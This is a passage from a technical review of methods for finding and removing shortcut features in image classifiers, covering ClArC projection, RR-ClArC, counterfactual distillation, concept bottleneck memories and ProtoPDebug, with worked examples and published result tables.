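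For reweighting, recall seems to matter more than precision. Giving extra weight to an image that doesn't need it does little harm, but missing one of 56 waterbirds on land loses scarce information. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes an automatic method that flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as the rare groups contain, so at least half of its flags were wrong. Retraining with the flagged images still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy in the common groups fell by one or two points. This evidence comes from a single run on one dataset.

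Dividing images by the wrong property is more serious. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) discusses a chest X-ray classifier that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex didn't help, and later research traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which appeared at different rates in men and women. In their own experiments, Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models with different groupings on three image datasets and one text dataset. Some groupings gave worse results than no correction.

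This is a problem for Clarify because its Error Score rises with this kind of disparity. A user who typed the name of the disadvantaged sex could get an encouraging score and correct the wrong thing. SLIM's clusters carry the same risk, and nobody names them. In CelebA, Xuan and colleagues show one cluster of people with glasses and another of white people, and balancing over glasses wouldn't stop a classifier from associating blond hair with women. The large gain for blond men suggests that enough of the other clusters did correspond to gender.

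### Leaving more of the work to models

Since these two papers, researchers have tried to automate writing the descriptions. *VibE* (2025) gives a GPT model captions of ten images a classifier handles badly and ten it handles well, and asks for ten concepts that distinguish them. It then uses CLIP to score each concept by AUROC, which covers all thresholds instead of only the best one. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) also finds spurious attributes automatically, and reports that its method matches or beats human supervision at making a model work on new kinds of images.

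Lee and colleagues found the opposite in 2024 with Bias-to-Text, an earlier automatic method. Its top keyword for "bighorn" was "goat", which is close to naming the animal, and other keywords described a single image. Retraining on its keywords slightly lowered accuracy on the harder images, from 45.2% to 44.3%. Newer language models may well produce better words, but neither this comparison nor the one in *Black Sheep in the Herd* tests the words themselves against a complete list of a classifier's weaknesses.

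*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* combines a written description with a judgement of attention. An expert describes how to recognise each class, and the program picks the training images on which the classifier is most confident, on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn and make a classifier confident. The program divides each image's heatmap into regions, and GPT-4o uses the expert's description to decide whether each region is relevant. Retraining then penalises the classifier for responding to the rejected regions, such as a hospital tag in the corner of a knee X-ray. GPT-4o examines every selected image, so no judgement has to spread to neighbours, but the correction depends on GPT-4o interpreting the images correctly.

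*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also uses a person's judgement, but the person looks at altered photographs generated by a program and decides whether to add each one to the training data. The experiments include a "random teacher" that accepts or discards the altered images by chance, to check that any improvement comes from the judgements and not just from extra data. A similar test with random phrases would show how much of Clarify's gain on CelebA comes from what people wrote.

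## Suppressing a feature everywhere or only where it misleads

The annotation loop ends with a direction that responds to an artefact, such as the rulers in skin images, and a person's judgement that the classifier shouldn't use the artefact. So far, the direction has only helped people find images, but a program can also use it to correct the classifier by removing the artefact's effect from the network's activations. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that Christopher Anders and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this.

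### Three ways to use the direction

The simplest member of the family is projection, or P-ClArC. Let $v$ be the artefact's direction, scaled to length 1, $a$ the activations of one layer for some image, and $\bar a^-$ the average activations of images without the artefact. The program replaces $a$ with

$$a' = a - v\,\big(v\cdot(a-\bar a^-)\big)$$

and passes the result to the remaining layers. The large bracket measures how far the image lies from the average clean image along $v$, and the subtraction sets that distance to zero. Afterwards, all images have the same position along $v$, whether they show a ruler or not. This needs no training, but the later layers keep weights that training had fitted to the old activations.

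RR-ClArC, the method of *From Hope to Safety* (2023), changes the weights instead. It trains the network a little further with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The gradient $\nabla_a \tilde f(a)$ shows how a class score changes as each activation rises slightly, so its product with $v$ is the change caused by slightly increasing the ruler feature. The penalty pushes this change towards zero, with strength $\lambda$. Training still includes the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, $\mathcal L_{\text{class}}$, so the network can learn to use other features.

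Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, return to projection but apply it only under certain conditions. For each image $x$, a rule $r(x)$ selects the artefacts to remove, and

$$a'=\begin{cases} a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a-\bar a^-) & \text{if } r(x) \text{ selects any artefact},\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions of the selected artefacts. With a single artefact, the formula reduces to the earlier one. When several artefacts have overlapping directions, the middle factor keeps the program from subtracting the shared part twice.

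The rule for when to suppress a feature can depend on the predicted class. In one of Bareeva and colleagues' examples, a network recognises horses by the hurdles they jump over, and its hurdle direction overlaps with stripes. Correcting only the images that the network labels "horse" does not affect zebra images. The rule can also depend on a second classifier that detects the artefact, or it can require both conditions. An expert can also look at each image's heatmap and trigger the correction by hand.

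### A worked example

Projection is harmless if every useful feature is perpendicular to the artefact's direction, but in this invented example one feature isn't. A layer has two activations, and rulers shift them along $v=(0.8,\,0.6)$. Dark pigment, a valid sign of melanoma, raises only the second activation, so its direction is $(0,1)$ and its cosine with $v$ is 0.6. The average clean image has activations $(0,0)$. The melanoma score is the second activation, and the network classifies an image as melanoma if the score is above 4.

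An image of a melanoma without a ruler has activations $(0,5)$. Its position along $v$ is $0.8\times0+0.6\times5=3$, so projection subtracts $3v=(2.4,\,1.8)$ and leaves $(-2.4,\,3.2)$. The score falls from 5 to 3.2, and the network misses the melanoma even though the image had no ruler to remove. The 36% loss is the square of the cosine, so at a cosine of 0.3 the loss would be 9%.

| Invented image | Activations | Score, no correction | Projection on every image | Projection if a ruler is detected | Retrained weights |
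|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mole | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless mole, ruler | (6.4, 4.8) | 4.8 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Melanoma | (0, 5) | 5 | 3.2 (wrong) | 5 | 5 |
| Melanoma, ruler | (6.4, 9.8) | 9.8 | 3.2 (wrong) | 3.2 (wrong) | 5 |

Even with a perfect detector, the reactive version misses the melanoma next to a ruler, because projection still removes part of the pigment feature in that image.

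The last column uses the weights $(-0.75,\,1)$ in place of $(0,1)$. They are perpendicular to $v$, so a ruler no longer affects the score, and all four answers are right. RR-ClArC can find weights like these because it continues training. Projection also preserves the difference between the groups in this example. It puts both moles at $(0,0)$ and both melanomas at $(-2.4,\,3.2)$, but the old weights no longer separate them at a score of 4. Real networks may not have weights that work this well, and *From Hope to Safety* warns that RR-ClArC can also lower accuracy on clean images if the artefact's direction overlaps with useful features.

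### Results on medical images

Pahde and colleagues compared the three methods on the collections with inserted artefacts described earlier. They tested each network on clean images and on "biased" ones, which all contained the black circle, the timestamp or the extra brightness. The uncorrected network in the table had the same further training as RR-ClArC but without the penalty.

| ResNet50 accuracy | ISIC2019 clean | ISIC2019 biased | HyperKvasir clean | HyperKvasir biased | CheXpert clean | CheXpert biased |
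|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Projection on every image | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Reactive projection | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Plain projection repaired much of the damage from the artefacts, but it lowered accuracy on clean endoscopy images by 14 points. The reactive version avoided this loss and did just as well on biased images, so nearly all the images that needed correction must have met the condition. The difference was larger in VGG16, where plain projection cut accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42% and the reactive version kept it at 84%.

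On biased skin images, RR-ClArC reached 76% and reactive projection only 60%. Pahde and colleagues attribute projection's weak result to the fixed weights, which prevent a network from learning a new strategy when it loses an old one. But RR-ClArC needs careful tuning, as the best values of $\lambda$ in their experiments ranged from 10 to 5 trillion.

The three methods only slightly improved the vision transformer's accuracy on biased skin images, from 27% to 30% or 31%. Penalizing the network's sensitivity to the artefact's pixels raised accuracy to 59%, but this method requires a mask for every image.

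### How much depends on the detector

Bareeva and colleagues made their tests harder for the condition that determines when to suppress a feature. Some tests used computer-drawn birds. In a two-class version, they added a green box to a third of the training images of class 0 and relabelled those images as class 1, so that the network would predict class 1 whenever the box was present. In a ten-class version, half the training images of class 0 contained between one and ten objects that appeared in no other class.

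In the two-class version, projection reduced a ResNet18's accuracy on clean birds from 98.8% to 40.1%. Clean birds of class 1 also activated the box direction, and projection pushed many of them into class 0. Applying the projection only when the network predicted class 1 gave the same 40.1%, because the network already predicted class 1 for those birds. With the detector, accuracy was 97.6% on clean birds and rose from 12.1% to 97.0% on birds with a box.

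In the ten-class version, projecting out all ten objects reduced the ResNet18's clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. With both conditions, it stayed at 93.3%. EfficientNet-B0, a smaller convolutional network, also kept most of its clean accuracy under both conditions (83.4%, from 86.6%), but its accuracy on images with the objects fell from 97.0% to 1.5%. Part of that drop is expected, because the objects had indicated the correct class. However, 1.5% is also below guessing, so the projection must have damaged the features of the bird itself too. Some of the objects' directions had cosines of up to 0.9 with the average direction of a class.

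Natural artefacts in ISIC2019 gave similar results. Projecting out plasters, skin markers and reflections lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images from 85.3% to 51.5%, and adding the two conditions brought it back to 84.4%. On images with these artefacts, accuracy still fell from 83.9% to 58.9%. The percentages fit a group of only 56 images, in which the drop amounts to 14 more errors.

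The detector also missed artefacts. When Bareeva and colleagues pasted reflections onto every test image, VGG16's accuracy fell to 20.1%. Projection on every image raised accuracy to 56.8%, but projection triggered by the detector raised it only to 27.6%. The detector was 93.4% accurate on held-out images, but this figure includes clean images, so it doesn't show how many reflections the detector found. If it had caught 93% of the pasted reflections, the two accuracies should have been close. Part of the gap may exist because projection on every image always removed all three artefact directions.

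So the condition protects clean images only when the detector recognises them as clean. An artefact that the detector misses still misleads the network, and a clean image flagged by mistake gets the full projection. These false alarms may also affect the images that projection harms most. Clean photographs with pale skin or white patches strongly activated the reflection direction, so they resemble images with reflections, and the formula subtracts more from them than from other clean images. Black circles and timestamps are easier to tell apart from skin and tissue than reflections are, which may be why the condition worked so well for Pahde and colleagues.

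The directions in these tests were probably better than most users could get. Bareeva and colleagues fitted them to pairs of images with and without the same artefact. For plasters in ResNet18, the direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the change in activations caused by adding a plaster. A direction fitted to the dataset's own plaster images had a cosine of only 0.17, so projecting along it would mostly remove something other than the plaster.

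### Losing a feature that was helping

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that accuracy can fall even if the correction leaves every core feature intact and those features fully determine the answer. In the paper's example, the right answer is $y=2z_1+2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are core features, and the spurious feature is $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1=1$, $z_2=0$, $s=1$ and $y=2$, so it contains no information about how $y$ depends on $z_2$.

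Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do. Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0. With $s$, it can give $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. But $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, so the model with $s$ indirectly gives $z_2$ a weight of $\alpha$.

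In a test case with $z_1=0$ and $z_2=1$, the right answer is 2 and the model without $s$ predicts 0. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, the model with $s$ predicts 1.5, so removing the spurious feature makes the error four times as large. If $\alpha$ is $-2$, the model with $s$ predicts $-2$, so removing the feature halves the error. Whether removing $s$ helps or hurts a group therefore depends on which features vary within it.

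Khani and Liang found the same unevenness in neural networks, including one that relied on earrings as a spurious feature when predicting whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. Removing spurious features lowered average accuracy, but accuracy rose by 30% for some groups and fell by 7% for others. A training method that also used unlabelled data recovered the lost average accuracy without making the model rely on the spurious feature again.

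### When another shortcut takes over

Removing hair colour from the CelebA classifier made it less robust to earrings. Li and colleagues documented this kind of replacement of one shortcut by another in 2023 as the "Whac-a-Mole" effect. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains it with a linear model that sums the features' contributions to each class's score. The core feature always adds to the score of the right class, and each shortcut adds to the score of the class it usually accompanies.

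Suppose a classifier for types of car gives 2 votes to the car itself, 1 to the background and 2.5 to an object beside the car. For a car with its usual background but an unusual object, the total for the correct type is $2+1-2.5=0.5$, and the classifier is right. If a correction removes the background's vote, which had been offsetting part of the object's, the total falls to $-0.5$ and the classifier is wrong.

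Cars with an unusual background and an unusual object go from $-1.5$ to $-0.5$, so they are still misclassified, but by less. Alavi proves that in this model, correcting more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower the accuracy of individual groups. It makes sense to correct the strongest shortcut first. If the first correction removes the object's vote, only the background's single vote remains, which can't outweigh the car's two, and the model classifies every group correctly.

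In simulations that matched these assumptions, the theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in group accuracy, and image networks showed the same pattern. The corrections were edits to the training images rather than projections, and when only half the images were edited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Networks also don't always replace one shortcut with another. The network trained to ignore skin markers, mentioned earlier, also relied less on plasters after that training.

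Ordinary tests can miss a replacement shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of correction methods, points out that these tests mostly check whether a model still uses the known shortcut. A classifier that switched from rulers to ink could pass. Another problem the survey identifies is that researchers seldom compare their methods with similar ones.

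### Correcting with generated counterexamples

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* offers such a comparison, along with a method that doesn't need a direction, called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). CFKD uses an image generator to alter a photograph until the classifier changes its answer. A person or program, called the "teacher", then judges whether the alteration changed anything that defines the class.

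In one dataset, a copyright tag tends to appear on pictures of smiling people. If the generator changes the classifier's answer from "smiling" to "not smiling" by fading the tag, the teacher rejects the change. CFKD then adds the altered picture to the training data, still labelled "smiling", and retrains the classifier. After several rounds, the generator had to change the mouth to change the answer. Because CFKD creates missing combinations itself, such as a smile without a tag, it works even if every smiling person in the training data has a tag.

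The benchmark measures average accuracy over four groups (each class with and without the shortcut). The first four datasets each had 1,000 training images and a very strong spurious correlation.

| Average group accuracy (2025) | No correction | Group DRO | DFR | Projection | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
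| Blond hair | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tissue slides | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

RR-ClArC matched or beat projection on all five datasets, in line with the medical results. CFKD performed best on four of them. On the follicle images, which show egg cells from rats, the shortcut was size. Growing follicles are usually larger than early ones, but the defining difference is their layers of cells. Size is hard to correct with a mask because it has no fixed position in the image.

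The team that developed CFKD also designed the benchmark, and argues that the comparison favoured the other methods because those methods received perfect group labels. But in most runs, the CFKD teacher was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation, and anyone who has such a network already has a classifier without the problem. A person acted as teacher only on the simplest dataset, which showed grey squares on grey backgrounds and had a weaker correlation. Human feedback clearly improved the classifier on that dataset, though less than the second network did, and random feedback reduced its accuracy to chance.

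If the generator changes both the tag and the smile, but the teacher notices only the tag, the new picture goes into the training data with the wrong label. Alavi simulated this error in otherwise noise-free data. A single wrongly accepted edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the model had fitted it. Limiting the size of the weights made the model less sensitive to such errors.

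CFKD also depends on the image generator. With three older generators, average group accuracy on the tissue slides was 48.4%, 50.8% and 55.3%, no better than without correction. The teacher must judge altered images one at a time, which the researchers consider impractical for a person once there are thousands.

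## Reusing a corrected concept on similar images

A program can also store a person's correction unchanged and look it up when it classifies a similar image. The corrections described so far instead change the training data, the network's weights or its activations. Reusing stored corrections is easiest in a *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from them, because people can correct the concepts directly.

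### Why a corrected concept affects only one image

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020. A concept bottleneck model consists of two networks:

$$\hat c = g(x),\qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

The concept predictor $g$ turns image $x$ into a list $\hat c$ of values for concepts such as "brown wings" or "hooked beak". The class predictor $f$ predicts the class $\hat y$ from this list alone. Training $g$ usually requires images that people have annotated with concepts.

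Suppose $g$ predicts black wings for a bird whose wings are brown. A person can set "black wings" to 0 and "brown wings" to 1, and $f$ then predicts the species again from the corrected list. This correction, called an *intervention*, changes the answer for only one photograph, because the model computes a new list for every image and the correction doesn't change the weights of $g$. $g$ will probably predict black wings again for the next photograph of the same bird in the same light.

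Correcting images one at a time takes a lot of work. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a standard model on CUB, a collection of about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. The model needed an average of 13 corrected concepts per image to get from about 68% accuracy to 90%. They added a small network that learns which concepts tend to occur together and uses each correction to update other concepts in the same image. For example, confirming white wings also raises the predicted probability of a white belly. In some tests, this cut the corrections needed for a given accuracy by more than 70%, but each new image still has to be corrected separately.

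### Storing corrections and looking them up

Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, spread corrections to other images with a method called CB2M, short for concept bottleneck memory model. It leaves both networks unchanged and adds a memory:

1. When a person corrects an image, the program stores the corrected concept values together with the image's *encoding* $e(x)$, the list of activations that enters the last layer of $g$.
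2. For each new image, the program computes the encoding and finds the nearest one in the memory.
3. If the distance between the two is no more than a threshold $t$, the program overwrites the new image's concepts with the stored ones. Otherwise it leaves them alone.
4. The class predictor $f$ then produces the class as usual.

The distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their encodings, $d(x,x')=\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert$. If encodings had only two activations, a corrected image at $(2,\,1)$ and a new one at $(2.3,\,1.4)$ would be 0.5 apart, so the correction would apply to the new image under a threshold of 1. The threshold is the only safeguard against reusing a correction where it doesn't fit. Two encodings can be close because both photographs show brown wings, but also because the photographs have similar backgrounds or lighting.

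Steinmann and colleagues look for the largest threshold at which reuse does no harm. Strictly, this would mean that a reused correction never turns a right answer into a wrong one, but for a whole dataset they require only that accuracy be at least as high with the memory as without it. They fill the memory with the model's mistakes on validation images, using the true concept values as corrections, and then try different thresholds on the training images.

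Taken literally, the looser condition can select a threshold that is much too high. Suppose reuse fixes 50 images and breaks 5 at a threshold of 4, but fixes 120 and breaks 115 at a threshold of 6. Accuracy at 6 is still slightly better than without the memory, so the rule selects 6, even though the net gain is only 5 images, compared with 45 at a threshold of 4. Testing the thresholds on training images instead favors a lower threshold. The model already classifies most of those images correctly, so reuse has few mistakes to fix and many right answers to break, and accuracy will drop sooner as the threshold rises.

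### Results on birds and digits

One test used CUB, and the others used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the MNIST tests, the concepts were the ten digits and the class was whether the digit was odd or even. One version removed 95% of the nines from the training set. In another, coloured MNIST, the model could use colour to identify the digit during training, but colour was misleading in the test.

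| Results from 2024 | CUB | MNIST, few nines | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections reused | 289 | 416 | 913 |
| Accuracy on images reached, before | 5.0% | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Accuracy on images reached, after | 88.7% | 93.7% | 85.9% |
| Accuracy on all images, before | 64.8% | 91.2% | 68.6% |
| Accuracy on all images, after | 69.1% | 94.0% | 74.9% |
| False positive rate | 0.84% | 1.14% | 3.23% |
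| False negative rate | 86.94% | 64.39% | 73.25% |
| Accuracy on all images after long fine-tuning instead | 74.7% | 91.8% | 88.1% |

For both error rates, the images that should receive a correction are the ones the model misclassified.

The coloured digits show how these figures fit together. The test set has about 9,000 images, of which the model classified about 6,170 correctly and 2,830 wrongly. The memory overwrote the concepts of 3.23% of the first group, or about 200 images. It missed 73.25% of the second group and so reached about 760. (Together that makes 960 and not 913, because each figure is an average over five runs.)

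Of the 913 images reached, the classifier got about 184 (20.1%) right before the correction and about 784 (85.9%) right afterwards. This gain of about 600 images roughly matches the rise in overall accuracy from 68.6% to 74.9%. About 129 of the images were wrong afterwards. Some of these may have been right before, but the published averages don't show how many.

The memory for this test held corrections for the model's mistakes on another 1,000 images. If its error rate was the same on those images, the memory held about 310 corrections, and the program reused each one about three times.

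The false positive rate doesn't measure over-generalisation in this test. Applying "this is a 7" to a 7 that the model had already recognised counts as a false positive but does no harm, while applying it to a misread 4 counts as successfully reaching the image, even though the label is wrong. Concept accuracy is more informative. A correction sets one digit to 1 and the other nine to 0, so naming the wrong digit gets two of the ten values wrong and gives a concept accuracy of 80%. The average on the images reached was 95.5%, which implies that about 22% of the reused corrections named the wrong digit. Some of these errors don't lower the class accuracy, because a 3 that inherits the correction for a 7 is still classified as odd.

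Reused corrections were much less accurate on a harder test. Steinmann and colleagues trained a model on MNIST and then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where it did no better than guessing (51.0%). The program reused corrections 7,809 times and raised accuracy to 57.3%. But concept accuracy on the images that received these corrections was only 87.3%, so by the same calculation, nearly two thirds of the reused corrections probably named the wrong digit.

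Reuse also depends on mistakes resembling one another. On ordinary MNIST, where the model was already 97.7% accurate, the few remaining errors were unusual and unlike one another. No test image was close enough to a stored mistake for the memory to have any effect.

### Adding corrections to the memory

Steinmann and colleagues tested how many corrections the method needs by filling the memory with 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the available corrections. On CUB, overall accuracy rose roughly in line with the size of the memory, while on the digits a quarter of the corrections was enough to bring an improvement.

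Accuracy on the images that received a correction, however, fell as the memory grew. A new image receives a correction if it lies within distance $t$ of any stored mistake. Even with a fixed threshold, a larger memory therefore covers more of the space of possible encodings, including parts where the nearest correction is wrong. Someone who tunes the threshold on 50 corrections should check it again at 500.

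### Simulated corrections and copied photographs

In these experiments, a program made the corrections instead of a person. It copied the true concept values from the annotations, so every stored correction was right and complete. The CUB annotations also make the task easier because Steinmann and colleagues, following earlier work, set each image's 112 concepts to the values most common for its species. A full correction therefore describes the species, which is almost enough to identify it. A person looking at one photograph could correct only what is visible in it, and would probably stop after a few concepts.

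The bird test is less demanding than it sounds because the test images were altered copies of the corrected photographs, with changed colours, blur, blacked-out areas or added noise. The nearest stored mistake therefore often came from the same photograph, so its correction was exactly right. The test provides good evidence that a correction can still work after a change in lighting, but little evidence about whether it works on another photograph of the same species.

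Even so, the memory missed 87% of the mistakes. In some cases there was no correction to reuse, because the model had classified the original photograph correctly and failed only on the altered copy. In others, the added noise moved the copy's encoding so far from the original's that it fell outside the threshold, which was the same for every kind of alteration.

Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the corrected images, did better than the memory in two of the three tests. It reached 74.7% on CUB, compared with 69.1% for the memory, and 88.1% on coloured MNIST, compared with 74.9%. Reaching these results took ten passes through the corrected images for CUB and five for coloured MNIST. After one pass, fine-tuning was still behind the memory, at 67.4% on CUB and 70.6% on coloured MNIST. The large difference on coloured MNIST makes sense if most of the mistakes come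 from relying on colour, because changing the weights can reduce that reliance for every image, while the memory only helps images close to a stored one.

Steinmann and colleagues reply that fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of computation, especially if it has to be repeated for each new correction, whereas adding an entry to a memory requires no training. They add that people can inspect the memory and delete a wrong correction, which is hard to do once fine-tuning has mixed it into the weights. They regard the two methods as complementary.

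The argument about training time is weak for the digit tests, where the concept predictor has two layers and takes almost no time to train. It would matter more for a large model in daily use. The argument about reversal is stronger. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) supports it with a classifier that works entirely by looking up similar images. Its memory holds the encodings and labels of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Deleting an entry removes its influence completely, as long as the network that computes the encodings wasn't trained on that image.

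The results of Geirhos and colleagues also suggest two improvements to CB2M, which relies on the single nearest correction. In their ImageNet memory, the nearest image alone gave the right label 81.1% of the time, while a vote among many neighbours that gave closer ones more weight was right 83.6% of the time. They then counted how often each stored image had contributed to a wrong answer and reduced the weight of those that had done so most often, which raised accuracy to 84.1%. A similar count for stored corrections would show which ones to delete, though it requires true labels for some of the images they are applied to. Inspecting the corrections alone can miss these, because a correction can be right for its own image but wrong for others on which it is reused.

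### Asking a person instead

The memory can also be used to flag likely mistakes without correcting them. The program marks a new image if enough stored mistakes lie close to it, and a person then corrects the image's concepts. A bad match then takes up a little of that person's time instead of producing a wrong answer.

A simpler way to find doubtful answers is to look for images whose top class has a low probability. On CUB, the two methods were about equally good, with an AUROC of 0.85 for the memory and 0.84 for the probabilities. The memory was clearly better when the model had learned a shortcut in training. On a version of CUB where a coloured patch in the corner indicated the species during training, the memory scored 0.85 and the probabilities 0.77. On coloured MNIST, the scores were 0.83 and 0.66. This is probably because a shortcut can make a model confident in a wrong answer.

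The right distance threshold has to be found by testing each case. For the birds, the best threshold for flagging was between 10 and 12, about three times the 3.5 used for reuse. This is consistent with the idea that a correction can be applied to less similar images if a person will check the result. But on coloured MNIST, the threshold for flagging (3 to 4) was lower than the one for reuse (7 to 8.5).

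A person who checks flagged images doesn't have to correct every concept. The 112 concepts in CUB form 28 groups, such as beak colour, and correcting the 10 most useful groups gave about 60% of the possible improvement. Correcting more than 19 groups added little.

### When correct concepts lead to wrong answers

Newer concept bottleneck models don't need people to annotate the concepts. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one on CLIP. A language model proposes the concepts for each class, and an object detector marks which of them appear in an image. The experiments count how many correct predictions become wrong when each image receives its own correction, which matters for any kind of reuse, but they don't test corrections on other images.

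For every test image, Shi and colleagues raised the values of the concepts labelled as present. With a moderate increase, the results were:

| Results from 2026 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Accuracy after | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 41.08% | 60.67% |
| Right answers broken | 2.67% | 9.92% |
| Accuracy with shuffled concepts | 81.08% | 53.54% |

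That is about 3,750 images fixed and 1,090 broken on ImageNet, and about 830 fixed and 440 broken on CUB. On CUB's bird images, the model lost more than one right answer for every two it gained, even though the concepts came from the images' own labels. Stronger increases did more damage.

The last row, where the program raised the same number of concepts but shuffled which ones, suggests what badly misplaced corrections could do. Accuracy hardly changed on ImageNet but fell by 23 points on CUB, where a few plumage details can separate one species from another.

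The gains may be somewhat inflated. In the training set, the detector searches each image only for concepts associated with its true class. If the test labels come from the same procedure, raising the values of those concepts gives the classifier information about the true class.

Shi and colleagues also show an edit that could affect every image. Their model computes a list of concept values for each picture and for each class name, then chooses the class whose list best matches the picture's. It classified one picture as "barbershop" partly because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture showed no such sign. Setting that concept to zero in the list for "barbershop" corrected the answer. If kept, the edit would apply to all later images, including pictures of real barbershops with such a sign. The paper shows its effect only on this one picture.

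### Telling a network to forget an image part

A person can also make a judgement with this kind of reach when the concepts have no names. A part-prototype network, a design from 2019, learns a few *prototypes* for each class, which are examples of image parts such as a particular head or wing. Each prototype $p$ is a list of features. For a new image, the network computes a similar list $q$ for every cell of a coarse grid and scores the match as

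$$\text{act}(p,q)=\log\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2+1}{\lVert p-q\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small constant. Each prototype keeps the score of its best-matching cell, and a weighted sum of these scores gives the class. If a patch of sea becomes a prototype for some species, every image with a similar patch of sea gets extra points for that species.

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, let people reject such prototypes. Their method, ProtoPDebug, shows a person the training images that match a prototype best, with the matching region highlighted. If the person says that the region isn't part of the object, the program cuts it out and adds its features to a list of forbidden parts. It then trains the network further with the penalty

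$$\ell_{\text{for}}=\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\;\max_{p\in P^y,\;f\in F_y}\text{act}(p,f),$$

where $v$ is the number of classes, $P^y$ holds the prototypes of class $y$, and $F_y$ holds the parts forbidden for that class. For each class, the penalty picks out the prototype closest to a forbidden part and pushes it away. The process repeats until people find nothing more to reject.

How far a correction reaches depends on how quickly the matching score falls with distance. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, as in the experiments, a prototype identical to a forbidden part gets a penalty of 18.4. The penalty drops to 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01 and to 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. So a judgement about one patch of sea mainly affects prototypes that are almost the same as that patch. Once such a prototype has moved, the change applies to every image that used to match it, whatever else the image shows.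 CB2M compares whole images, so it could place two photographs with the same patch of sea far apart if the birds in them look different.

In the first experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues put a coloured square into the training images of three bird species, with a different colour for each, and left the test images without squares. With ProtoPDebug, forbidding one cut-out per colour, three in total, was enough for the network to do as well as one trained without squares. A rival method, which penalises matches outside regions that people marked by hand, gained nothing from three marked images and still fell short of that performance when every training image was marked. Squares are close to an ideal case for ProtoPDebug, because a square of a given colour looks the same in every photograph.

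Real backgrounds vary more, so the team also tested five species for which the network depended heavily on the background. Groups of ten crowd workers judged the prototypes, taking about six seconds per image and agreeing 96% of the time. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.56 to 0.69, and the share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose from 68% to 90%. After workers had rejected branches and sky, the network started using the sea as a shortcut for one species, so the team needed a second round.

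The last experiment used 250 chest X-rays from people with COVID-19 and 7,390 from people without it. Rejecting prototypes that lay outside the body or on the arms raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54 on X-rays from other collections, but the classifier is still far too unreliable for medical use.

People can limit a judgement to one class because each class has its own list of forbidden parts. In the paper's example, someone forbids snow for "wolf" but still allows it for a class such as "winter". This would also work for the flower that is spurious for a butterfly but core for a daisy. For an artefact like the lettering on an X-ray, the person can add the part to every class's list at once. CB2M doesn't offer this choice and applies a stored correction to any image within the threshold.

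ProtoPDebug can over-generalise too. If a blue square and a real blue wing have similar features, forbidding the square will also push away a prototype for the wing. To prevent this, people can put good parts on a second list, which training rewards prototypes for matching. The bird experiments didn't use this list, and the X-ray experiment used it only in the final round. Bontempelli and colleagues report overall scores and don't count the images that lost a useful match. Undoing a mistaken judgement is also harder than deleting an entry from a memory, because the weights have changed and someone would have to restore an earlier copy of the network.

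## Editing a classifier's weights from one example

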